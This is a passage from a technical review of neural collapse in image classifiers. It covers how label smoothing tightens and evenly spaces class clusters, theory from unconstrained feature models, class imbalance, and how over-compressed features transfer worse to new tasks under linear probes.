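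$$\Sigma_W = \frac1N\sum_{k,i}(h_{ki}-\bar h_k)(h_{ki}-\bar h_k)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B = \frac1K\sum_k(\bar h_k-h_G)(\bar h_k-h_G)^\top$$

$$NC_1 = \frac1K\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $h_{ki}$ is the feature vector of example $i$ of class $k$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along the directions in which the class means differ. Suppose three class means form an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the center. If the examples scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, NC1 is 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.013.

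Because NC1 is a ratio, doubling all the features leaves it unchanged. This is useful for studying smoothing, which shrinks the features and the distances between them. But NC1 doesn't measure scatter in directions where the class means are all the same, such as the 503 spare directions of the ResNet, so it can be near zero even when examples still differ in those directions. Papyan and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires all of $\Sigma_W$ to vanish.

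NC2 and NC3 compare matrices after scaling each to length 1. Let $W$ hold the templates as columns and $\bar H$ the class means, measured from the overall mean:

$$NC_2 = \left\|\frac{W^\top\bar H}{\|W^\top\bar H\|_F}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\Big(I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)\right\|_F,\qquad NC_3 = \left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{\bar H}{\|\bar H\|_F}\right\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Each column of $W^\top\bar H$ holds the average logits of one class, apart from the biases. Suppose a network has these averages:

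| Images of | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Dogs | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Trucks | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a truck, and NC2 is 0.46. NC2 would be zero if every class had the same logit for its own label and the same lower logit for the other two. Smoothed targets also push the logits toward this pattern, so smoothing should reduce NC2 directly.

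### Smoothed and hard targets over 800 epochs

Guo and colleagues tested this in the 800-epoch runs that produced their calibration results, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They used the same learning rates and weight decay for hard and smoothed targets. With smoothing, NC1 and NC2 fell faster and ended lower on all three datasets. Training and test error also fell faster, and the final test error was lower. NC3 was low under both losses, so templates and class means lined up about equally well with either loss.

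They also recorded NC1 and NC2 every ten epochs and plotted one against the other. At the same NC1, the smoothed networks had a lower NC2, meaning that their classes were more evenly spaced when the clusters were equally tight. Smoothing therefore does more than speed up the same process.

They then varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. NC1 and NC2 followed a U shape, with weaker collapse when $\alpha$ was very small or very large, and NC3 barely changed. A very small $\alpha$ gives nearly hard targets. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the targets are almost uniform and give the network little to learn from, while the features and templates shrink so much that noise dominates. The collapse measures were fairly stable for $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.8.

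Guo and colleagues argue that even spacing (NC2) improves accuracy on new images, while very tight clusters (NC1) are a sign of overfitting. In their view, smoothing helps because it favors the spacing. Their experiments can't establish this, because smoothing strengthened both properties and no run changed the spacing while holding the tightness fixed. Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results count against a simple version of the claim, since the smoothed network formed neater triangles but was no more accurate. Guo and colleagues promised insight into "performance benefits" in their 2024 abstract, but in the version published in 2025 they write more cautiously of the method's "impact" on performance.

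The argument about tight clusters has better support as an explanation of overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that, as training on CIFAR-10 went on, misclassified test images gathered more closely around the mean of the class the network wrongly chose. An image near the center of the wrong cluster gets a high probability for the wrong class, which fits the late rise in calibration error in the same run.

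### A model with free features

In the linear classifiers that Beck and colleagues analyzed, the inputs to the last layer are fixed. The unconstrained feature model, on which Guo and colleagues base their analysis of weight decay, goes to the other extreme. It treats the features of every training example as free variables and optimizes them directly, together with the templates:

$$\min_{W,H,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{k,i}\ell\big(W^\top h_{ki}+b\big)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

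Here $\ell$ is the hard-target or smoothed loss and $H$ holds the features of all $N$ examples. The reasoning is that a very large network can map each training image to almost any feature vector, so its earlier layers hardly restrict the features that the last layer receives. The penalty on $H$ takes the place of weight decay on those earlier layers.

In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022, not the MaxSup group) proved that with balanced classes, every best solution of this model is fully collapsed, whether the loss uses hard targets, label smoothing or focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. They also showed that under smoothing, every local minimum is a best solution. At every other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads downhill, so gradient descent should be able to escape.

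Hard targets also lead to equal wrong logits because of the penalty on size, even though the hard-target loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. Suppose two wrong logits have to average −1. If both are −1, their exponentials add up to 0.74. If one is 0 and the other −2, the sum is 1.14, which leaves less probability for the labelled class. Equal wrong logits therefore give the lowest loss for a given average.

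Guo and colleagues solved the model exactly. If there are at least as many features as classes, every example of class $k$ has the logit $a(K-1)$ for its own class and $-a$ for the others. The gap between them is

$$Ka = \log\!\left(\frac{K}{d+\alpha}-K+1\right),\qquad d=\sqrt{KN}\,\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

as long as $d+\alpha$ is below 1. With no weight decay, $d$ is zero and the formula reduces to the best gap for a single example, log 91 for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. (The theorem in the 2024 version prints both the templates and the features too large by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which would make the logits $K$ times too large. The lemma behind it has the right scale.)

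For ten classes, the gaps are:

| Weight decay term $d$ | Hard targets | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.21 | 5.23 | 4.50 |
| 0.05 | 5.25 | 4.51 | 4.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 3.19 |

The class means form the same simplex at every setting of smoothing and weight decay, and only its size differs. Smoothing changes the size a great deal when weight decay is weak and much less when it is strong. At the optimum, each class mean points in the same direction as its template, and the product of the two lengths equals the labelled logit. When the gap between the labelled logit and the others halves, features and templates each shrink by about 30 percent.

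The model therefore predicts that smoothed and hard-target networks end up with the same arrangement, but Guo and colleagues measured a difference after 800 epochs. The two results are compatible if the hard-target networks had not yet reached their optimum. Similarly, Zhou, You and colleagues found that sufficiently large networks trained for long enough had about the same test accuracy under all the losses they compared. Where one loss does better, they attribute its advantage to training that stops short of the best solution. On this view, smoothing's gain in accuracy would shrink with longer training and larger networks. They did not examine robustness or transfer to other tasks.

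### Why smoothing gets there sooner

Guo and colleagues explain the speed by the curvature of the loss near its minimum. The loss surface there is shaped like a bowl that may be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the flat ones.

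In the free-feature model, with either the templates or the features held fixed, the condition number (leaving out directions with no curvature) is $K p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the best solution gives the labelled class. Smoothing lowers $p_t$ and therefore the condition number, but only slightly. With ten classes and very weak weight decay, the condition number is 9.99 for hard targets and 9.09 for $\alpha = 0.1$. This 9 percent reduction seems far too small to explain a clear difference in training speed.

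The curvature of the loss suggests a better explanation. For a single example, the curvature with respect to the logits is $K p_t p_n$ in the direction that widens the gap, where $p_n$ is the probability of each wrong class. It is only $p_n$ in the directions that shift probability just between wrong classes. The wrong logits become equal by moving along these flat directions. At the optimum $p_n$ is $(d+\alpha)/K$, so with $d = 0.001$, smoothing at 0.05 makes the flat directions 51 times as curved. Measured with respect to the features, the factor is about 29, because the smoothed network has shorter templates.

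Guo and colleagues used the same learning rates for both losses, so greater curvature in the flat directions should speed up progress along them. This would also explain why the smoothed networks had more evenly spaced classes at the same tightness. But the size of the effect depends heavily on weight decay, and at $d = 0.05$ the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.7. The calculation also describes the loss close to the minimum, while much of the difference in the experiments appeared earlier in training.

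### Similar classes and fixed lengths

The model's features are free variables, so they have no connection to the images they represent. In the model, toy poodles and miniature poodles collapse to two points that are as far apart as the points for poodles and cleavers. In Müller and colleagues' ImageNet network, the two poodle classes formed an arc because the network could not fully separate them. A real network is likely to be further from the model's solution when the dataset has more classes that are hard to tell apart.

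Some newer theory does connect features to inputs. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that a three-layer network almost always reaches NC1 if it trains for long enough. The paper tests the theory partly on features extracted by an ImageNet network. The theorem covers how tightly the features cluster, and it doesn't extend to the features of new images. Zhou, You and colleagues cite experiments in which test features did not collapse.

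Smoothing doesn't lead to collapse in every version of the model either. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) fixes the length of every feature vector and template and multiplies the logits by a scale τ. In its simulations with $\alpha = 0.1$, 16 features and three examples per class, smoothing produced collapse when τ was small but not when it was large. When τ is large enough, the solutions with the lowest loss are not collapsed.

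A short calculation suggests why. With vectors of length 1, a perfect simplex gives a logit gap of $\tau K/(K-1)$. For ten classes, this matches the smoothed target of 4.51 when τ is about 4.1. At a higher τ, the simplex makes the network more confident than its target, and the loss falls if the features turn away from their template. If there are spare dimensions, different examples of a class can turn in different directions, which keeps them apart. This doesn't happen in the ordinary model because the features can become shorter instead.

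### Unequal classes

Real datasets often violate the assumption of balance, with many examples of some classes and few of others. Heavy imbalance can cause minority collapse, in which the templates of the rare classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) derives the condition for this under hard targets. If each rare class has $n_B$ of the dataset's $N$ examples, the templates become identical once the combined penalty $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ reaches $\sqrt{n_B}/N$.

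In one experiment, five classes had 500 examples each and five had 100, so the predicted threshold was 10/3,000, or 0.0033. The rare classes merged at that value. The prediction of about 0.0045 for three common classes and seven rare ones also held. The theory was less accurate for complete collapse, where all the features and templates become zero. The predicted threshold was 0.0102, but the threshold in the experiments was between 0.0086 and 0.0094. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives similar thresholds for a model in which features cannot be negative, and recommends weaker regularization to avoid complete collapse.

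These papers analyze hard targets, and Guo and colleagues' solution for smoothing requires balanced classes, but one can repeat the argument for minority collapse with smoothed targets. Smoothing multiplies the part of the target that distinguishes one rare class from another by $1-\alpha$, so the threshold should fall to $(1-\alpha)\sqrt{n_B}/N$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the rare classes would merge under a penalty 10 percent weaker than with hard targets. This modest effect is a prediction that still needs to be tested in a trained network.

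Less extreme imbalance changes the spacing between classes without merging them. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, studied hard targets in the free-feature model as weight decay approaches zero. Each example's logits had the same pattern as with balanced classes, one high value and equal low ones, however unequal the class sizes were. But the features and templates that produce these logits were no longer equally spaced. Smoothing should lead to the same arrangement in this limit, because the best logits for a single example don't depend on the size of its class.

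*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that averaging the loss within each class first, and then across classes, restores the simplex. An example from a class of 100 then counts five times as much as one from a class of 500. The proof covers ordinary cross-entropy and a version that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

### Earlier layers and discarded detail

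Training with softened labels may also rearrange the earlier layers. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) replaced the label at each training step with a random one with probability $p$, which matches label smoothing on average. In a network with 240 hidden neurons trained on an artificial task with 60 inputs, a typical input activated about 94 hidden neurons without this noise and about 47 with $p = 0.2$. Test error fell from 49 to 21 percent.

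Cornacchia and colleagues also proved that, in a broad class of networks with two output classes, a small training step on a misclassified example shrinks the weights of every layer. But training with noisy labels took longer, while smoothing sped up training in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Random labels make each step noisier, whereas smoothing uses only their average, so smoothed networks may not show the sparser activity.

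Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, analyzes the loss of detail using information theory. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as little information as possible about the input for a given amount of information about the label. Kudo shows that, if the model is flexible enough and identical inputs never carry different labels, the outputs of a network trained with smoothing approach the best trade-off between the two. In experiments, smoothed networks were insensitive to factors that carried no information about the label, and to factors that added none once another factor was known. A dog's pose or the grass behind it may be such a factor for a network that names breeds, even though another task could depend on it.

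## Over-compressed classes and transfer to new tasks

People often reuse a trained network for a second task because labelled data are expensive and the network's features already describe images well. In the simplest form of this transfer learning, they freeze the network, replace its last layer with a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, and train the probe on the network's features, so it can use only the information those features retain.

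Over-compression is the loss of so much within-class variation that the features are no longer useful for other tasks that depend on it. For example, a network might be trained to name animals, with a single class for dogs, and its features then used to sort dogs by coat and posture. If training has mapped all the dogs to nearly the same point, the probe receives almost the same input for a sleeping poodle as for a running greyhound.

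*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a network that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles maps every new picture to one of two points. A probe on these features can give only one answer for each point. If the new task is to name the ten original classes, which are equally common, the probe can be right at most 20 percent of the time, even though the pictures for both tasks come from the same source.

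Label smoothing moves networks some way toward over-compression. Kudo trained networks to name the CIFAR-10 object in inputs that also contained a handwritten digit unrelated to the label. Smoothing removed much of the information about the digit from the internal representations, without significantly improving accuracy. The unsmoothed network would have been better for a later task that required reading the digits.

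### Measuring how compact a class is

The most thorough study of this cost is by Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They measure the distance between two images by the angle between their feature vectors. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of that angle, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. The within-class distance averages it over all pairs of images in the same class, and then over classes:

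$$\bar d_{\text{within}} = \frac1K\sum_{k}\frac{1}{N_k^2}\sum_{m,n}\big(1-\cos(h_{km},h_{kn})\big)$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, and $h_{km}$ is the feature vector of image $m$ of that class. The total distance does the same for all pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself:

$$\bar d_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\frac{1}{N_jN_k}\sum_{m,n}\big(1-\cos(h_{jm},h_{kn})\big)$$

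Class separation compares the two:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, with an average distance of 0.2 within each class and 0.8 between them. The total distance is 0.5 and $R^2$ is 0.6. If training shrinks the distance within each class to 0.05, the total becomes 0.425 and $R^2$ rises to 0.88. If that distance falls to 0, $R^2$ is 1. When the classes are balanced and each feature vector is scaled to length 1, $R^2$ is also the share of the features' total variance that comes from differences between the class means.

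$R^2$ can also rise because the classes move apart while each stays as spread out as before, so it helps to check the within-class distance too. In ImageNet networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, smoothing lowered the within-class distance from 0.311 to 0.263 and the total distance from 0.521 to 0.486, so the rise in $R^2$ came entirely from tighter classes.

Ordinary ImageNet networks are far from full collapse, where NC1 is zero. Kornblith and colleagues measured an NC1 of 21.2 for networks trained with hard targets and 9.0 for networks trained with label smoothing.

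### Nine training objectives

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight runs for each. They tuned each objective on held-out training images, and for label smoothing they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 0.12. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image datasets. They repeated the experiment with Inception v3, using three runs for each objective, to check that the results didn't depend on one network design.

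Smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 77.6 percent for the ResNet-50 and from 78.6 to 78.8 percent for Inception v3. It raised $R^2$ from 0.349 to 0.420 and from 0.356 to 0.441. The accuracy of the linear probes, in percent, was:

| New task | ResNet-50, hard targets | ResNet-50, smoothed | Inception v3, hard targets | Inception v3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 74.6 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
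| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 55.4 | 53.6 | 59.3 | 56.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.0 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 60.3 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 92.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 94.0 | under 92 | 94.0 | 92.4 |

Label smoothing lowered probe accuracy on seven of the eight datasets for both network designs and raised it only on Pets. The ResNet-50 lost an average of about 1.7 points, nearly three times its gain on ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, the smoothed features led to about 440 more mistakes on the 8,041 test images.

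The smoothed networks had trained for longer, 180 epochs against 146, but this doesn't explain why their features transferred less well. Kornblith and colleagues tested the features every six epochs during a single run of each objective, and hard targets gave the best features on most datasets throughout training.

Smoothing also hurt transfer to images very unlike those in ImageNet. On 22,431 chest X-rays, probes on the smoothed features were worse at detecting all five conditions tested, by 0.5 to 1.3 points of AUROC (here, the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it). In 2025, Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing lowered probe accuracy on all six datasets they tried, by 0.3 points on Pets and by 4 to 6 points on four of the others.

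Results were more mixed for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features. With the ResNet-50, smoothing lowered this classifier's accuracy on five datasets and raised it on Birdsnap, SUN397 and Pets. So how much smoothing hurts transfer depends partly on how the new task uses the features.

Label smoothing is a mild case of over-compression. The table lists all nine objectives in order of class separation, with their ImageNet accuracy and their linear-probe accuracy on three of the new tasks.

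| Objective | Main change from hard-target softmax | R² | ImageNet | Food-101 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-target softmax | none | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | softened targets | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | a separate yes-or-no question for each class | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | random removal of features during training | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
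| Logit normalization | logit vectors of fixed length | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra weight decay | stronger penalty on the last layer's weights | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Logit penalty | penalty on the size of the logits | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | features and templates of fixed length | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | squared differences instead of cross-entropy | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

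All eight alternatives were more accurate on ImageNet than hard targets, although the gain from squared error was not statistically significant. All eight also increased class separation, but label smoothing increased it the least, raising $R^2$ about a seventh as much as squared error did.

Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. In one exception, logit normalization separated the classes less than the logit penalty did, but its features transferred worse to Cars and Food-101. The objectives also differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone can't show that compact classes caused the lower probe accuracy.

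The choice of distance affects $R^2$ more for label smoothing than for most of the other objectives. With Euclidean distance, the smoothed networks had an $R^2$ of 0.366, against 0.337 for hard targets. This gap is less than half the one measured by angle. Angles ignore the lengths of feature vectors, so the smoothed features probably still varied noticeably in length within each class.

### How far is too far

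A cleaner test uses cosine softmax to vary how separated the classes are while keeping the objective the same. Cosine softmax computes each logit as the cosine of the angle between the features and a class template, divided by a temperature $T$, plus a per-class constant. The temperature is fixed during training, and a higher value forces tighter classes.

Raising the temperature $T$ from 0.01 to 0.08 leaves the images in a class much less room to differ. With 1,000 classes, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ sets a target of about 90 percent probability for the right class, which takes a logit gap of 9.1. This requires the cosine with the right template to be 0.09 higher than with the others at $T = 0.01$, and 0.73 higher at $T = 0.08$. If the features are perpendicular to the wrong templates, they can lie up to 85 degrees from the right one at the lower temperature but only 43 degrees at the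 higher one.

Kornblith and colleagues trained networks at eight temperatures. Six of them are below, with accuracy in percent and the best result in each column in bold:

| Temperature | R² | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | **62.9** | **93.6** | 91.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.475 | 77.5 | 51.8 | 87.4 | **92.3** |
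| 0.04 | 0.562 | **77.6** | 45.1 | 82.2 | 91.7 |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | **77.6** | 25.7 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

From 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changed, while probe accuracy fell by 19 points on both Cars and Flowers. A developer looking only at ImageNet accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one of these networks over another.

No single value of $R^2$ marks the point where compression becomes excessive. Accuracy on Stanford Cars was highest with the loosest classes in the sweep, so any tightening was too much. Accuracy on Pets was highest at an $R^2$ of 0.475, and accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same at every value from 0.475 up. Classes are therefore over-compressed only relative to a task the network is later reused for.

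The sweep also gives a rough check on how much of the harm from smoothing comes from class separation. The smoothed network's $R^2$ of 0.420 lies between the second and third rows. Interpolating between them predicts a probe accuracy of about 55 percent on Cars, where the measured value was 54.8, and about 70.5 percent on Food-101, where it was 72.7. Separation therefore seems to explain much of the loss on Cars, but the interpolation overstates the loss on Food-101.

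Accuracy can also improve with little added compression. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions applied during training, raised the hard-target network's accuracy from 77.0 to 77.7 percent, slightly more than smoothing did, while $R^2$ rose only from 0.349 to 0.353. Combining objectives that act on the last layer, such as smoothing and dropout, brought no further gain, which suggests that they work in similar ways. But when Kornblith and colleagues combined AutoAugment with alternative objectives, accuracy rose further.

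$R^2$ is an imperfect measure of what a probe can use. A probe can multiply a small difference between two features by a large weight, so shrinking a class doesn't by itself erase the information in it. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a measure of collapse should stay the same when the features change in ways that don't affect performance on a new task. The index it proposes correlates strongly with accuracy on several downstream tasks, and more strongly than earlier measures do.

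### When the new task shares the old classes

Compact classes help when the second task uses the same classes as the first. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the last layer of each ImageNet network with a new one, trained to recognize the same 1,000 classes using features from only 40,000 validation images. On the other 10,000, the hard-target features gave the worst results, and features with greater class separation did substantially better. With about 40 examples of each class, the new layer can locate a tight cluster more reliably than a loose one.

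"Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?" describes features with greater class separation as overfit "not to the pretraining datapoints, but to the pretraining *classes*". Such features work better on new images of the pretraining classes but worse on new classes. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes, the networks trained with hard targets were 65.0 percent accurate, and those trained with the other eight objectives scored between 65.3 and 65.9 percent.

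This also explains the exception for Pets. Of its 37 breeds of cat and dog, 25 are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues matched each ImageNet class to a class in each new dataset and used the ImageNet network's predictions with no new training. Accuracy was 71.2 percent on Pets, but only 4.0 percent on Cars and 7.6 percent on Flowers. None of the 196 car models is an ImageNet class, and only one of the 102 flowers is. Smoothing lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy most on Cars and Flowers.

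Smoothing can lower accuracy on a new task even when its classes share names with ImageNet's. It lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, where nine of the ten classes correspond to ImageNet classes or groups of them. CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller and blurrier than ImageNet photographs, and one CIFAR-10 class can cover many ImageNet classes, as "dog" covers 90 breeds.

In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition from a simplified model, a two-layer network after one training step. With two training classes, the network learns mainly one direction in the input space, $\beta$, which runs between the classes' average inputs. Its response to a new class with average input $\mu$ depends on $\beta\cdot\mu$. The sign of this product determines which training class the new class resembles, and its size determines how strongly.

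If a network is trained to distinguish cats from trucks, its features push lions and buses apart, because lions resemble cats and buses resemble trucks. Lions and tigers both resemble cats, so training makes their features more alike. Training does almost nothing to help distinguish between classes that resemble neither cats nor trucks. A new class forms a tighter cluster the more it resembles the training data, but two new classes separate well only if they resemble different training classes.

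In experiments on cars, birds, shop products and clothes, unseen classes usually clustered better when the network had trained on similar classes. Adding more training classes helped only when they were related. The theory covers a single training step with a squared-error loss, so it explains how the choice of classes shapes the features, but not the compression late in training that label smoothing strengthens.

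These conditions help to reconcile studies that seem to disagree. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) reports that the more a pretrained network's features collapse around the new task's classes, measured on that task's training data, the higher its transfer accuracy. If the features already gather each car model into its own tight cluster, a probe can easily tell the car models apart. Collapse around the old classes makes this harder when it puts all the car models into the same cluster.

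*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the intuition that a classifier should separate two target classes more accurately when the features of each vary little compared with the distance between the classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that, for tasks with very few labelled examples, a class needs to be compact only along the directions that affect the decision. For example, a probe that separates poodles from greyhounds needs the poodles' features to vary little along the line between the two breeds, but they can vary freely with posture if posture changes them in another direction.

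### Fine-tuning the whole network

Fine-tuning, which retrains all the layers on the new task, almost eliminates the disadvantage of smoothed features. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned networks for every objective and dataset, choosing the learning rate and weight decay separately each time. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 86.2 percent after pretraining with hard targets and 86.3 percent with smoothing. On Cars, where the probes had differed by 5.5 points, the fine-tuned networks scored 91.3 and 91.2 percent.

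Fine-tuning helped even a network pretrained with squared error, raising its accuracy on Cars from 15.3 percent with a linear probe to 91.4 percent. The best objective was only 0.2 points ahead of hard targets on average, which wasn't statistically significant. Cosine softmax and logit normalization ended about a point behind, mostly because of poor results on SUN397.

Fine-tuning probably undoes the damage from label smoothing because the choice of objective affects only the last layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, measuring whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. Most layers were highly similar whatever the objective, and consistent differences appeared only from about the thirteenth of the ResNet-50's sixteen blocks.

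By contrast, *Limitations of Neural Collapse* also compared checkpoints saved at different points during pretraining and found that the more collapsed ones had lower accuracy on new tasks after fine-tuning. But the checkpoints also differ in how long the whole network has trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Kornblith and colleagues' results are better evidence about the choice of objective because they come from comparing networks at the end of tuned training runs.

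Zhou and colleagues also found similar results with and without smoothing when they pretrained a small vision transformer on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to label every pixel of a scene. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 42.4 percent with smoothing and 42.1 percent without it. The compression therefore matters mainly to people who use the features as they are, for example because they have too little data or computing power to retrain the whole network.

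### Letting a class keep several clusters

If features transfer poorly because training packs each class into one cluster, a loss that allows several clusters per class should give better features. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring*. Their example is ImageNet's "football helmet" class, which contains photographs of helmets alone and of players wearing them in a match. Ordinary training merges the two kinds of picture although they look very different, and they call this overfitting to the original task.

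The method replaces the linear last layer with a vote. For each training image, it finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and raises the share of similarity-weighted votes that go to the correct label. An image only needs to share its class with most of its neighbors, so within one class, pictures of helmets alone can form one cluster and pictures of matches another. Training starts with 400 neighbors and ends with 40, because a large neighborhood late in training would pull the separate clusters together.

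They pretrained ResNet-style networks on ImageNet and tested them on nine other datasets. SimSiam, in the last row, learns from images without any labels. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Pretraining | Linear probe, average | Aircraft | Cars | Pets | Fine-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 68.5 | 37.1 | 46.9 | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| Neighbor vote | 77.6 | 56.8 | 69.2 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
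| SimSiam (no labels) | 75.9 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 82.8 | 88.0 |

The neighbor vote improved the average probe by 9 points, but fine-tuning reduced the gain to less than half a point. On Pets, which shares many classes with ImageNet, the ordinary network did as well as the new method and much better than SimSiam. On aircraft and cars, SimSiam, which trains without labels, did far better than the ordinary network. Both patterns fit the shared-class explanation.

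The method also adds a small module between the features and the loss and compares images using a slowly updated copy of the network. Either change might improve the features, so the 9 points are an upper estimate of the gain from allowing several clusters. The experiment compares ways of using labels and doesn't test label smoothing.

### Compact features for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tight clusters can also help a network detect inputs that belong to none of its classes. When each known class occupies a small region, an unfamiliar input is more likely to land in the empty space between them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that in the layers of a VGG17, an older convolutional network, stronger collapse correlated with better detection of unfamiliar images (0.77) and worse linear transfer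 (−0.60).

They concluded that one set of features can't serve both purposes, and built a network with two. The main part, the encoder, trains with a penalty that spreads the features out. For each image in a batch of $N$, the penalty measures the distance to the nearest other image, after scaling the features $h$ to length 1:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\frac1N\sum_{n}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\|h_n-h_i\|\Big)$$

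Harun and colleagues trained with a penalty that becomes very large if the features of any two images nearly coincide, so classes can't shrink to points. They followed the encoder with a small projector whose frozen weights are arranged as a simplex, which promotes collapse. They also used label smoothing at 0.1 because it strengthens collapse in the projector and the last layer.

They trained three network designs, including a very small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny), on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. In the table, lower NC1 means tighter classes. Transfer error is the error rate of linear probes, and missed detections are the unfamiliar images the network accepts when its threshold admits 95 percent of familiar ones.

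| Network | Layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three designs, the compact projector was better at detecting unfamiliar images, while the looser encoder transferred better to new tasks. Detection was still poor, since even the best network accepted almost two-thirds of them.

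The two-part VGG17 had a transfer error of 41.9 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for an ordinary VGG17. Much of this improvement came from a separate change to how the encoder normalizes activations. With the usual batch normalization, the two-part network's transfer error was 52.0 percent, worse than the ordinary network's. For the vision transformer, the two-part design improved detection but barely changed the transfer error, which went from 52.7 to 52.6 percent.

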